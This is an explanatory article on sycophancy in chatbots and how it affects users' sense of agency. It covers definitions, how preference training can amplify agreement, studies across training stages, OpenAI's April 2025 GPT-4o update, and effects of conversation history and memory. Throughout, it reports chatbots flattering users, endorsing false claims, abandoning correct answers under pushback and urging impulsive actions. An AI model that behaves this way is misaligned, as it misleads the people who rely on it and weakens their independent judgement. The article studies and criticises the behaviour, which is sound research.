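# Sycophancy and the reflection of user intent in chatbots, and their effect on users' sense of agency

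## What are sycophancy, mirroring and the sense of agency?

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even if this makes the reply less accurate or candid. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a mistaken claim, praise weak work, or take the user's side in a quarrel that only the user has described. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The two concepts are related because many people now discuss personal decisions with chatbots, and a chatbot that follows the user's lead can still affect what the user decides.

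Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that her friend Tom has cancelled dinner twice this month and that she has started to wonder whether he is avoiding her. The chatbot replies that her worry makes sense, that repeated cancellations often mean somebody is pulling away, and that people who dislike conflict tend to withdraw rather than say what is wrong. Ruth had never thought of Tom as someone who dislikes conflict, but she thinks it fits. She takes the reply as independent confirmation of her suspicion and leaves Tom off her birthday guest list.

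Ruth supplied the suspicion, and the chatbot added a motive for Tom. Ruth seems to be leading, since she picked the topic and the chatbot only answered. The decision was also hers, in the sense that nobody else struck Tom off the list, but she counted the chatbot as a second observer when there was only one. Each step from "she raised it" to "she was in charge" to "the conclusion is her own" needs its own argument, though the steps are easy to miss.

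### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes the conversation so far and calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next. It adds one and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it using feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which people pick the reply they prefer from several, a second model learns to predict their choices, and that model's scores guide the chatbot's further training.

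Everything the model had about Tom came from Ruth. It could draw on general patterns in its training text about how friendships cool, which may be sound, but its only information on whether Tom was avoiding her was two cancelled dinners and a hint. Researchers call such a hint a cue, meaning anything in a user's messages or stored history that points to a preferred answer. A mutual friend might have known that Tom's mother was ill, but the chatbot had no access to that information, so its agreement added nothing to the evidence about him.

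### The main kinds of sycophancy

When AI researchers adopted the word "sycophancy", it still implied a human motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which described sycophants as people who will do anything to please you in the short term, regardless of the consequences. Later work mostly defined sycophancy by behaviour alone, because experimenters can observe what a model writes but not an intention behind it.

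Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since superseded. The simplest kind of sycophancy they found was agreeing with a false claim. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, while adding that they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with Meta's LLaMA 2 the worst affected. An assistant may also drop a right answer under pressure. To test this, the experimenters offered no rival answer, but wrote that they didn't think the reply was right and asked if the assistant was sure. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The third kind is biased feedback. Comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution were more positive when the user claimed to have written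 it or to like it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it, although the text was the same.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image, including where no fact can settle the matter. Whether Tom is avoiding Ruth is one such matter, since nobody can look it up the way they could check a rice statistic. Social sycophancy can even take the form of disagreement. When a user confesses to having done something wrong, the chatbot may reply that they did nothing wrong, which contradicts what they said but is what they hoped to hear.

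*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links sycophancy to the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. A reply can protect face by praising the user or by withholding a correction, and one way to withhold a correction is to accept the terms of the question. For example, a chatbot asked how to approach a difficult coworker can give a page of sensible tips without raising whether the coworker is difficult. Across eight models and some 3,000 personal questions, the chatbots accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for human advisers. Since people also tend to answer the question put to them, this measure probably counts a good deal of ordinary conversation as sycophancy.

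### Telling sycophancy from its neighbours

A chatbot that agrees with a user is not necessarily being sycophantic, since the user may be right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or a needed correction. The second condition is hard to check because a single conversation does not show what the chatbot would have written without the cue.

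*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by putting opposite opinions to the same model, twenty times each. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side in 100 per cent of trials and with the other in 95 per cent, so it was following the user. On the shape of the earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. On vegetarianism, it agreed with one side in 85 per cent of trials and never with the other, which looks like the model's own leaning rather than the user's. The same check would work on Ruth's exchange. She could report the same two cancellations but add that Tom is probably overloaded at work. If the chatbot then explained, just as warmly, that busy people often cancel dinners, that would show its earlier reply was following Ruth's guess.

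Mirroring is broader than sycophancy. It means reproducing the user's wording, tone, framing or viewpoint, whether or not this misleads. A chatbot that answers a terse question tersely does no harm, for example. But Sharma and colleagues found that mirroring can mislead. They asked assistants to analyze famous poems attributed to the wrong poet, such as a John Donne poem credited to Sylvia Plath. Assistants that could identify the real author when asked often repeated the user's mistake.

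Politeness also looks like sycophancy, but *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns against treating the two as the same, since courteous and cooperative replies are often good for the user. Personalisation fits replies to what the system has on record about someone. It makes an answer better for that person when it leaves meat out of a vegetarian's recipes, whereas changing the verdict on Tom according to Ruth's mood does not make the verdict any truer.

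Hallucination, the production of statements with no basis in reality or in the available data, can occur without any hint from the user. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, add that a sycophantic reply may be factually accurate, because its defining feature is its orientation towards pleasing. This is in slight tension with definitions that require a loss of accuracy. The two views can be reconciled where a reply includes only the true things that the user would like to hear, since such a reply misleads as a whole even though each sentence is true.

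Du and colleagues also compare chatbots with human flatterers. A skilled flatterer has something to gain, creates openings for praise, and often flatters in front of other people, who may see through it. A chatbot has no career to advance, and it mostly waits for the user to reveal an opinion, then agrees in private, where nobody else can notice the flattery. This waiting is a large part of why Ruth seems to be leading.

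### Where researchers disagree about the word

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seventy papers that use the term and sorted the behaviours by whether the reply responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly (through framing, omission or tone). The table gives the number of papers on each combination, and a paper can count more than once.

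| What the reply responds to | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A claim someone can check | 44 (endorsing an error) | 11 (leaving a false premise uncorrected) |
| An opinion or interpretation | 30 (adopting the user's view) | 16 (omitting the alternatives) |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 (flattery) | 1 (quietly lowering the standard) |
| The user's feelings | 11 (endorsing any reaction) | 5 (avoiding unwelcome feedback) |

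Researchers have therefore concentrated on the behaviour that is easiest to score. The chatbot's answer to Ruth is mainly an example of omitting alternatives, the subject of sixteen papers.

Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or closely related topics. Of these, 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean that any one expert's ratings could stand in for the rest. Averaging the ratings of all 106 raised the reliability to 0.960. The group's average therefore gives a stable ranking of the behaviours, even though one researcher's view of what counts as sycophantic poorly predicts another's.

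The experts rated dropping a correct answer after pushback as the most sycophantic behavior, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, and presenting information selectively to support the user's opinion scored almost the same. Omitting feedback that might hurt scored only 0.39. Mirroring the user's communication style fell just below neutral, at −0.27, while giving simpler replies to users who seem less educated scored −0.56 and a generally positive tone scored −0.64. Reflecting the user's interpretation of a subjective matter without offering other plausible viewpoints, which is close to Ruth's case, averaged 1.11. Most of these experts would therefore probably call the reply she got sycophantic, though not flagrantly so.

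For replies about the user's position, experts gave explicit and implicit forms nearly the same ratings (1.13 and 1.20). For replies about the user as a person, they rated explicit flattery much higher than implicit flattery (1.15 and 0.14). The statistical evidence for this contrast is modest, and the contrast was no longer significant when the researchers recoded all negative ratings as neutral.

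Results depend on how sycophancy is defined. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT, the benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues built for social sycophancy, ranked it the least. Experiments on users also differ in their definitions and comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) counts only active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning as sycophancy, and mainly compares it with a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives. The effect may differ in size when the comparison is a chatbot that argues back.

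Some legislators define the term by its effects on people. A California bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119, as amended in March 2026, covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues object that the bill does not identify which behaviours have that effect. The definition also assumes that one can tell when a person's autonomy has suffered, and the person's own impression may not be enough to show this.

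### Feeling in control and being influenced

The standard examples of the sense of agency are small physical actions. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) mentions flipping a light switch and feeling that you made the room brighter. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is the background sense of control that accompanies a voluntary action when you aren't thinking about it. The judgement is the considered belief that you caused an outcome, and it draws on context and prior beliefs. The two can conflict. If you are alone in a room, you may get a result that feels wrong and still conclude that you must have caused it.

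People can have a sense of agency over things they don't control. Moore notes that many pedestrian-crossing buttons in New York do nothing because timers run the lights, and that most people who press them never notice. Cab drivers in St. Louis in the 1960s threw dice harder when they needed a high number.

Kong argues that this research has neglected an earlier stage, the experience of making up one's own mind ("I chose this option"), and that generative AI can influence people at that stage, before they act. For now this is more a proposal about what to measure than a finding, but it is relevant to Ruth's case, where the question is whether she made up her own mind, not whether she did the typing.

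Autonomy means governing one's beliefs and choices by one's own reasons and values, so it is not a feeling. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason one's own. Steering is a chatbot's influence on the direction of a conversation or on the user's later choices. It can happen without any plan, even when the user asks all the questions.

Ruth's sense of agency is intact, and it is accurate in the narrow sense that she did decide about the birthday. But the chatbot still steered her. She began the conversation wondering and left it with an account of Tom's character that helped settle the guest list. Whether she decided autonomously is harder to say. She would stand by her reasons if asked, but one of them was her false belief that somebody else had noticed the same thing. She may still be right about Tom. The pedestrian in New York takes credit for a change in the lights that a timer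 caused. Ruth made the opposite error when she took her own suspicion, repeated in the chatbot's reply, for a second opinion.

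## Why does training on people's preferences make chatbots agree with them?

Developers train chatbots to write replies that people prefer, and people prefer agreeable replies slightly more often than accuracy alone would justify. Training can turn this slight bias into a strong tendency to agree. Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy this causes, because tests at successive stages of training find a good deal of it before training on preferences begins.

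### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's choices between replies is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation. For Ruth's message about Tom, one reply might agree that he is probably pulling away. Another might say that two cancelled dinners are weak evidence and ask what else is going on in his life. A rater picks one, and raters do the same for thousands of other messages.

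Nobody can rate every reply a chatbot might write, so the model that learns to predict the raters' choices, called a reward model, gives any reply a numerical score. Developers fit the scores to the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here x is the user's message and any earlier conversation, y₁ and y₂ are two replies, r(x, y) is the score of reply y, and P is the probability that a rater prefers y₁. P is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 55 per cent when y₁ scores 0.2 higher, and about 88 per cent when it scores 2 higher. The scores reflect whatever influenced the raters' choices. If raters chose the reply that sided with Ruth because it felt kinder, the reward model gets the same training data as if they had chosen it for being right.

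### From scores to replies

Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without the penalty, training would push the chatbot towards whichever single reply scores highest. In the idealised case, where training runs to completion, the result is a "tilted" version of the original model:

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

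In this formula, p₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes reply y to message x, and p(y|x) is the probability after training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β pushes the model harder towards high scores. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and rescaling the results makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model sides with Ruth 30 per cent of the time and raises doubts the other 70 per cent, and that the agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 30:70 to about 222:70, so the trained chatbot agrees 76 per cent of the time, even though raters chose the agreeing reply only 55 per cent of the time.

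The jump is larger when developers push the chatbot harder towards raters' preferences by setting a lower β. Agreement would rise only to 34 per cent with β = 1, but to 96 per cent with β = 0.05. If raters had instead preferred the doubting reply by 55 to 45, the same training (at β = 0.1) would have cut agreement to about 5 per cent. So preference training doesn't inherently favour agreement, and a small change in what raters prefer can make the chatbot either more or less likely to agree.

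### The early experiments

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large test in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They showed models a short biography of a user that stated the user's views on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, then asked a multiple-choice question on that topic. A model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about half the time. Agreement increased with model size, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it, according to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

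This study is weak evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy, though writers often cite it for that claim. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the large models already agreed with users before any RLHF. They also cite a rerun of one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models, which found little or no sycophancy. The origin of the behaviour was therefore unclear from the start.

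Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the ratings. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on pairs held back for testing, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, which is close to the 5-point lean that was enough in Ruth's example.

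The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and used them to test Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2. A persuasive reply endorsing the misconception outscored a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still won 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access. This suggests that part of the problem is raters' ignorance rather than their vanity, since raters who can't tell which reply is right have to go by how convincing each one sounds.

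Using this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues selected the best of up to 32 replies with it, the selected replies agreed less with users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so RLHF cannot have been its only source. But RLHF also failed to remove it, which it should have done if the reward model strongly penalised sycophancy.

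### When training amplifies the lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition that separates these outcomes. Take a message in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the starting model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. For each group, calculate the average of exp(r/β), weighting replies by how often the starting model writes them. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing group has the higher average. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here.)

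When training pushes the chatbot only weakly towards high-scoring replies (a large β), comparing average scores is enough to predict whether agreement will become more common. When the push is strong (a small β), rare replies with very high scores can determine the result. Suppose that every correction scores 0.1, while 99 in 100 agreeing replies score 0 and one exceptionally charming one scores 1. Agreement has a much lower average score, and with β = 1 its share falls from 30 to 28 per cent. With β = 0.1, however, the charming reply gets a weight of about 22,000 and agreement rises to 97 per cent, so a developer who checked only the reward model's average scores would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

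Training also increases agreement less when the starting model is already very likely to give the right answer. If the model agrees with the false belief only 1 per cent of the time, a score advantage of 0.2 at β = 0.1 raises that to 7 per cent, whereas the same advantage raises 30 per cent to 76.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

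They also derive a correction to the reward. On messages where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing reply:

λ = β · ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing replies, and M₀ is the average for correcting ones. If Ruth's suspicion were false, M₁/M₀ would be exp(2), so the penalty λ would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This penalty exactly cancels the score advantage of agreeing replies and returns agreement to its starting level of 30 per cent, but no lower. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this penalty changes the trained chatbot least. They did not test it in training, although they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty. To use it, the developer must have a reliable way to detect agreement and must know that the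 user is wrong, and nobody at the company knows whether Tom is avoiding Ruth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how strongly raters prefer agreeable replies in three datasets. In many pairs the two replies were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. The figure was also 59 per cent in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing replies, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference is reasonable because it appears where the user was right.

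The datasets differ most on wrong claims about morality or relationships. In response to these claims, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, and in HH-RLHF, by 3.4 points, but lost more often than it won in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement most when they wrote the message themselves, because they may believe the wrong claim. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it is right.

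### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

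In an invented example, the primary signal scores an agreeing reply 0.1 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 higher. Training on the primary signal alone, with β = 0.1, reduces the share of agreeing replies from 30 to 14 per cent. If the thumbs signal gets 30 per cent of the weight, the combined score favours agreement by 0.05. The share then rises from 30 to 41 per cent, even though the primary signal still scores agreement lower and has most of the weight.

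OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results. Its user trials looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The new reward had already trained the model to do well on much of this, so the model was likely to do well in the trials.

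By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April it published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and, in its later post, to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process.

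This is good evidence that user ratings can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published no comparison with the same update trained without those ratings.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Before preference training, a model is pretrained on text and then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example conversations. Either stage could teach it to agree. Perez and colleagues suggested that online discussions often bring together people with similar views, so a model that predicts such text well will predict agreement.

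In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models after each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores as percentages. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the second measures how often it matches the user's opinion (50% would be neutral), and the third measures social sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Released model |
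|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
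| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy, the kind closest to Ruth's case, rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of fine-tuning, then changed little. OLMo 3's tendency to match users' opinions increased most after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

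Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. The average fine-tuning example triggered it about as strongly as the average preference example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The datasets that triggered it most strongly tended to involve personas, named individuals and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased".

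This is the best evidence against attributing all sycophancy to human ratings, but many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger models that had already gone through preference training. A small model could therefore have picked up sycophancy by imitating a larger one that had learned it from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. Their models are also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters.

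Yao and colleagues suggest that the disagreement over origins arises partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and measured how far a user's claim shifted the probabilities of the answers and whether it changed the top answer. Every pretrained model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Mentioning an option without claiming it was correct had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so some of this apparent deference is closer to repeating what appears in the prompt.

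The tendency to give way in conversation developed differently. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version abandoned them more often. When the user suggested a wrong alternative after the model had answered, the later versions switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched almost as often when they had been confident in their original answer. In one model family, however, compliance peaked after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. Pretrained models gave way much more often in Yang and colleagues' test, perhaps because it used longer rebuttals with arguments and citations and graded free-form answers.

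Training a model to follow instructions may also teach it to agree with users. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned on instructions, which involves no rankings of replies. The smallest fine-tuned model repeated the user's opinion 26 per cent more often than the original model did. Most of the fine-tuned models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time when no user had endorsed them, but all of them tended to agree once a user had. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training examples had not taught the models to tell an opinion from an instruction. In support of this, all but the smallest model rejected the false sums after extra training on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion.

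Commercial interest encourages sycophancy less directly, through what a company chooses to reward, measure and release. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models increase engagement, while users bear most of the risk. Users also tend to rate agreeable chatbots highly, so a company that sincerely tries to please them can end up with a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI's trials measured usage patterns, among other things, and the company released the update because users responded positively. This shows how commercial pressure could lead to sycophancy, but not that anyone wanted a sycophantic chatbot.

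### Separating the causes

Testing a model after each training stage shows when sycophancy appears, but not always why. To isolate the raters' influence, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same messages and replies, using ratings from the users themselves for one and from independent, well-informed raters for the other. To isolate imitation, it could fine-tune a model on examples written entirely by people and check whether the early rise in social sycophancy disappears. Internal records of which measures a company used to decide on a launch would help test the commercial explanation, as would comparing models trained with and without engagement data.

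The developers of today's leading chatbots do not publish full training recipes, so it is hard to say how far these chatbots still depend on human ratings. In 2023, Claude 2's reward model already combined human ratings of helpfulness with AI ratings of harmlessness. In May 2025 OpenAI listed whether users like an answer as one consideration, alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour. The open models that Yang and colleagues studied learn from preference data, replies written by other models, and tasks with checkable answers.

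Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI judges could avoid inheriting the raters' bias, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee's team asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the instructions were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model using a judge that rewarded either the value or its opposite.

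Rewarding any of the 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, rewarding the value sometimes produced more inappropriate agreement and sometimes less.

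## How does a chatbot echo a user's cues over a long conversation?

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a user's early hint keeps affecting later replies, as does the chatbot's own agreement with that hint. Many products also save notes about the user and add them to later conversations. In experiments, this history often makes chatbots more agreeable, though the effect doesn't appear in every model. It can also make a chatbot resist what the user now wants.

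### How a cue persists

The numbers inside a language model do not change during a conversation. For each new reply, the software sends the model the earlier messages again, with the latest one at the end. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, write this as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

yₜ = M(u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, uₜ)

Here M is the model, u₁ to uₜ are the user's messages, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the chatbot's replies. The input includes the earlier replies, so what the chatbot writes at turn 1 influences what it writes at turn 2.

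Suppose Ruth next asks whether she should say something to Tom. She doesn't repeat her suspicion, but the input still contains it, along with the chatbot's reply, which called her worry sensible and suggested that Tom dislikes conflict. The most natural continuation is advice on how to approach a friend who avoids conflict. If Ruth then writes that Tom has always been a bit like that, the input contains the same idea from both her and the chatbot, although it all started from two cancelled dinners and a guess.

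If Ruth starts a new conversation a week later, the cue is gone unless the product has a memory feature. Such a feature typically uses a model to extract details from past conversations, then adds them to the input of new ones. It might have saved the note "Ruth's friend Tom avoids conflict and is pulling away", which leaves out that Ruth was only wondering.

The chatbot echoes Ruth's cue if it repeats her suspicion as strongly as she expressed it. It amplifies the cue if it states the suspicion more strongly or adds to it, such as by suggesting a motive for Tom. It locks in an earlier direction if it keeps following the old suspicion when she asks for something different. For example, if Ruth learns that Tom's mother has been ill and asks for a warm birthday invitation, the chatbot might write a guarded one that mentions the cancelled dinners. Ruth supplied the suspicion, but the chatbot's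 use of it now conflicts with what she wants.

### Two weeks of real conversations

The most realistic test of these effects is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, asked students who already used chatbots regularly to send their ordinary text queries to a study chatbot for two weeks. The analysis covers 38 students from 11 US colleges, with political views from very liberal to very conservative. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept one continuous conversation per person, all of which was resent to the model with every query. On average, participants made 90 queries and their conversations reached about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

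The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the poster had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies, and its scores matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 per cent of a sample.

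Each model answered with no history, with a participant's conversation, and with a short profile that a model wrote from that conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without history, then the estimated change in percentage points when context was added.

| Model | No history (%) | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
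| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, was therefore least affected by conversation history. Llama's result is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to leave out the 38 per cent of real conversations that made it produce gibberish.

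A conversation's history can also make a chatbot more agreeable without containing any cues from the user. Jain and colleagues replaced real conversations with unrelated machine-written ones of the same length, mostly about facts and writing tasks. Sycophantic replies still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, a large part of the rise seen with real conversations. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article about the study from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. The experiment didn't vary length on its own, so this remains a guess. Still, the results mean that a chatbot that grows more agreeable over a long conversation is not necessarily echoing anything the user wrote.

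The same team separately tested whether models adopt a user's viewpoint, which is closer to strictly echoing the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion, once with the participant's conversation in the input and once without. Participants saw both explanations in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how well each matched their own politics.

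On average the conversation made no significant difference, but it did when it revealed the participant's politics. The researchers had each model guess the participant's political views from the conversation. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate according to 45 per cent of participants, and GPT 4.1 Mini's according to 71 per cent. When a guess was very accurate, the model's explanations matched the participant's views better, by a quarter to half a point, than when the model could infer nothing. Few of these students would have stated their political views while asking for help with coursework, so a cue does not have to be a stated opinion.

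### Why stored profiles can have a larger effect

A short profile increased agreement more than the full conversation behind it, perhaps partly because Jain and colleagues supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply. They suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The figures for profiles come from a simple imitation of the memory features in commercial chatbots, because developers do not offer the real features through the interfaces that researchers use.

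Other work also links sycophancy to the step that turns a conversation into a profile. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with plain chat history in five models, using machine-written conversations. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and extracting the memories accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a summary keeps a user's conclusion but drops the hesitation around it, as in the note about Tom.

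In a control experiment in *PersistBench* (2026), five models answered the same 200 questions with and without stored memories. Removing the memories made all five considerably less sycophantic, but they still failed about 30 per cent of the time. That figure may be too high, because the model that scored the replies was given the memories in both conditions. It may have marked a reply as fitting the user's beliefs when the chatbot had no information about them.

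Personalisation increases some kinds of sycophancy but not others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) also used posts from the Reddit forum. Personalised replies hedged more and validated the user's feelings more, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to be lenient about who was to blame. On open-ended questions, they accepted the user's framing less often than replies without personalisation. The finding on blame conflicts with the large increases that Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles on a similar question. The two studies supplied personal information in different ways, which could explain the difference.

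Stored details can also improve an answer, as with the vegetarian's recipes. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore checks whether a chatbot ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the task requires. For example, the chatbot would need to update Ruth's note about Tom once she mentioned his mother's illness.
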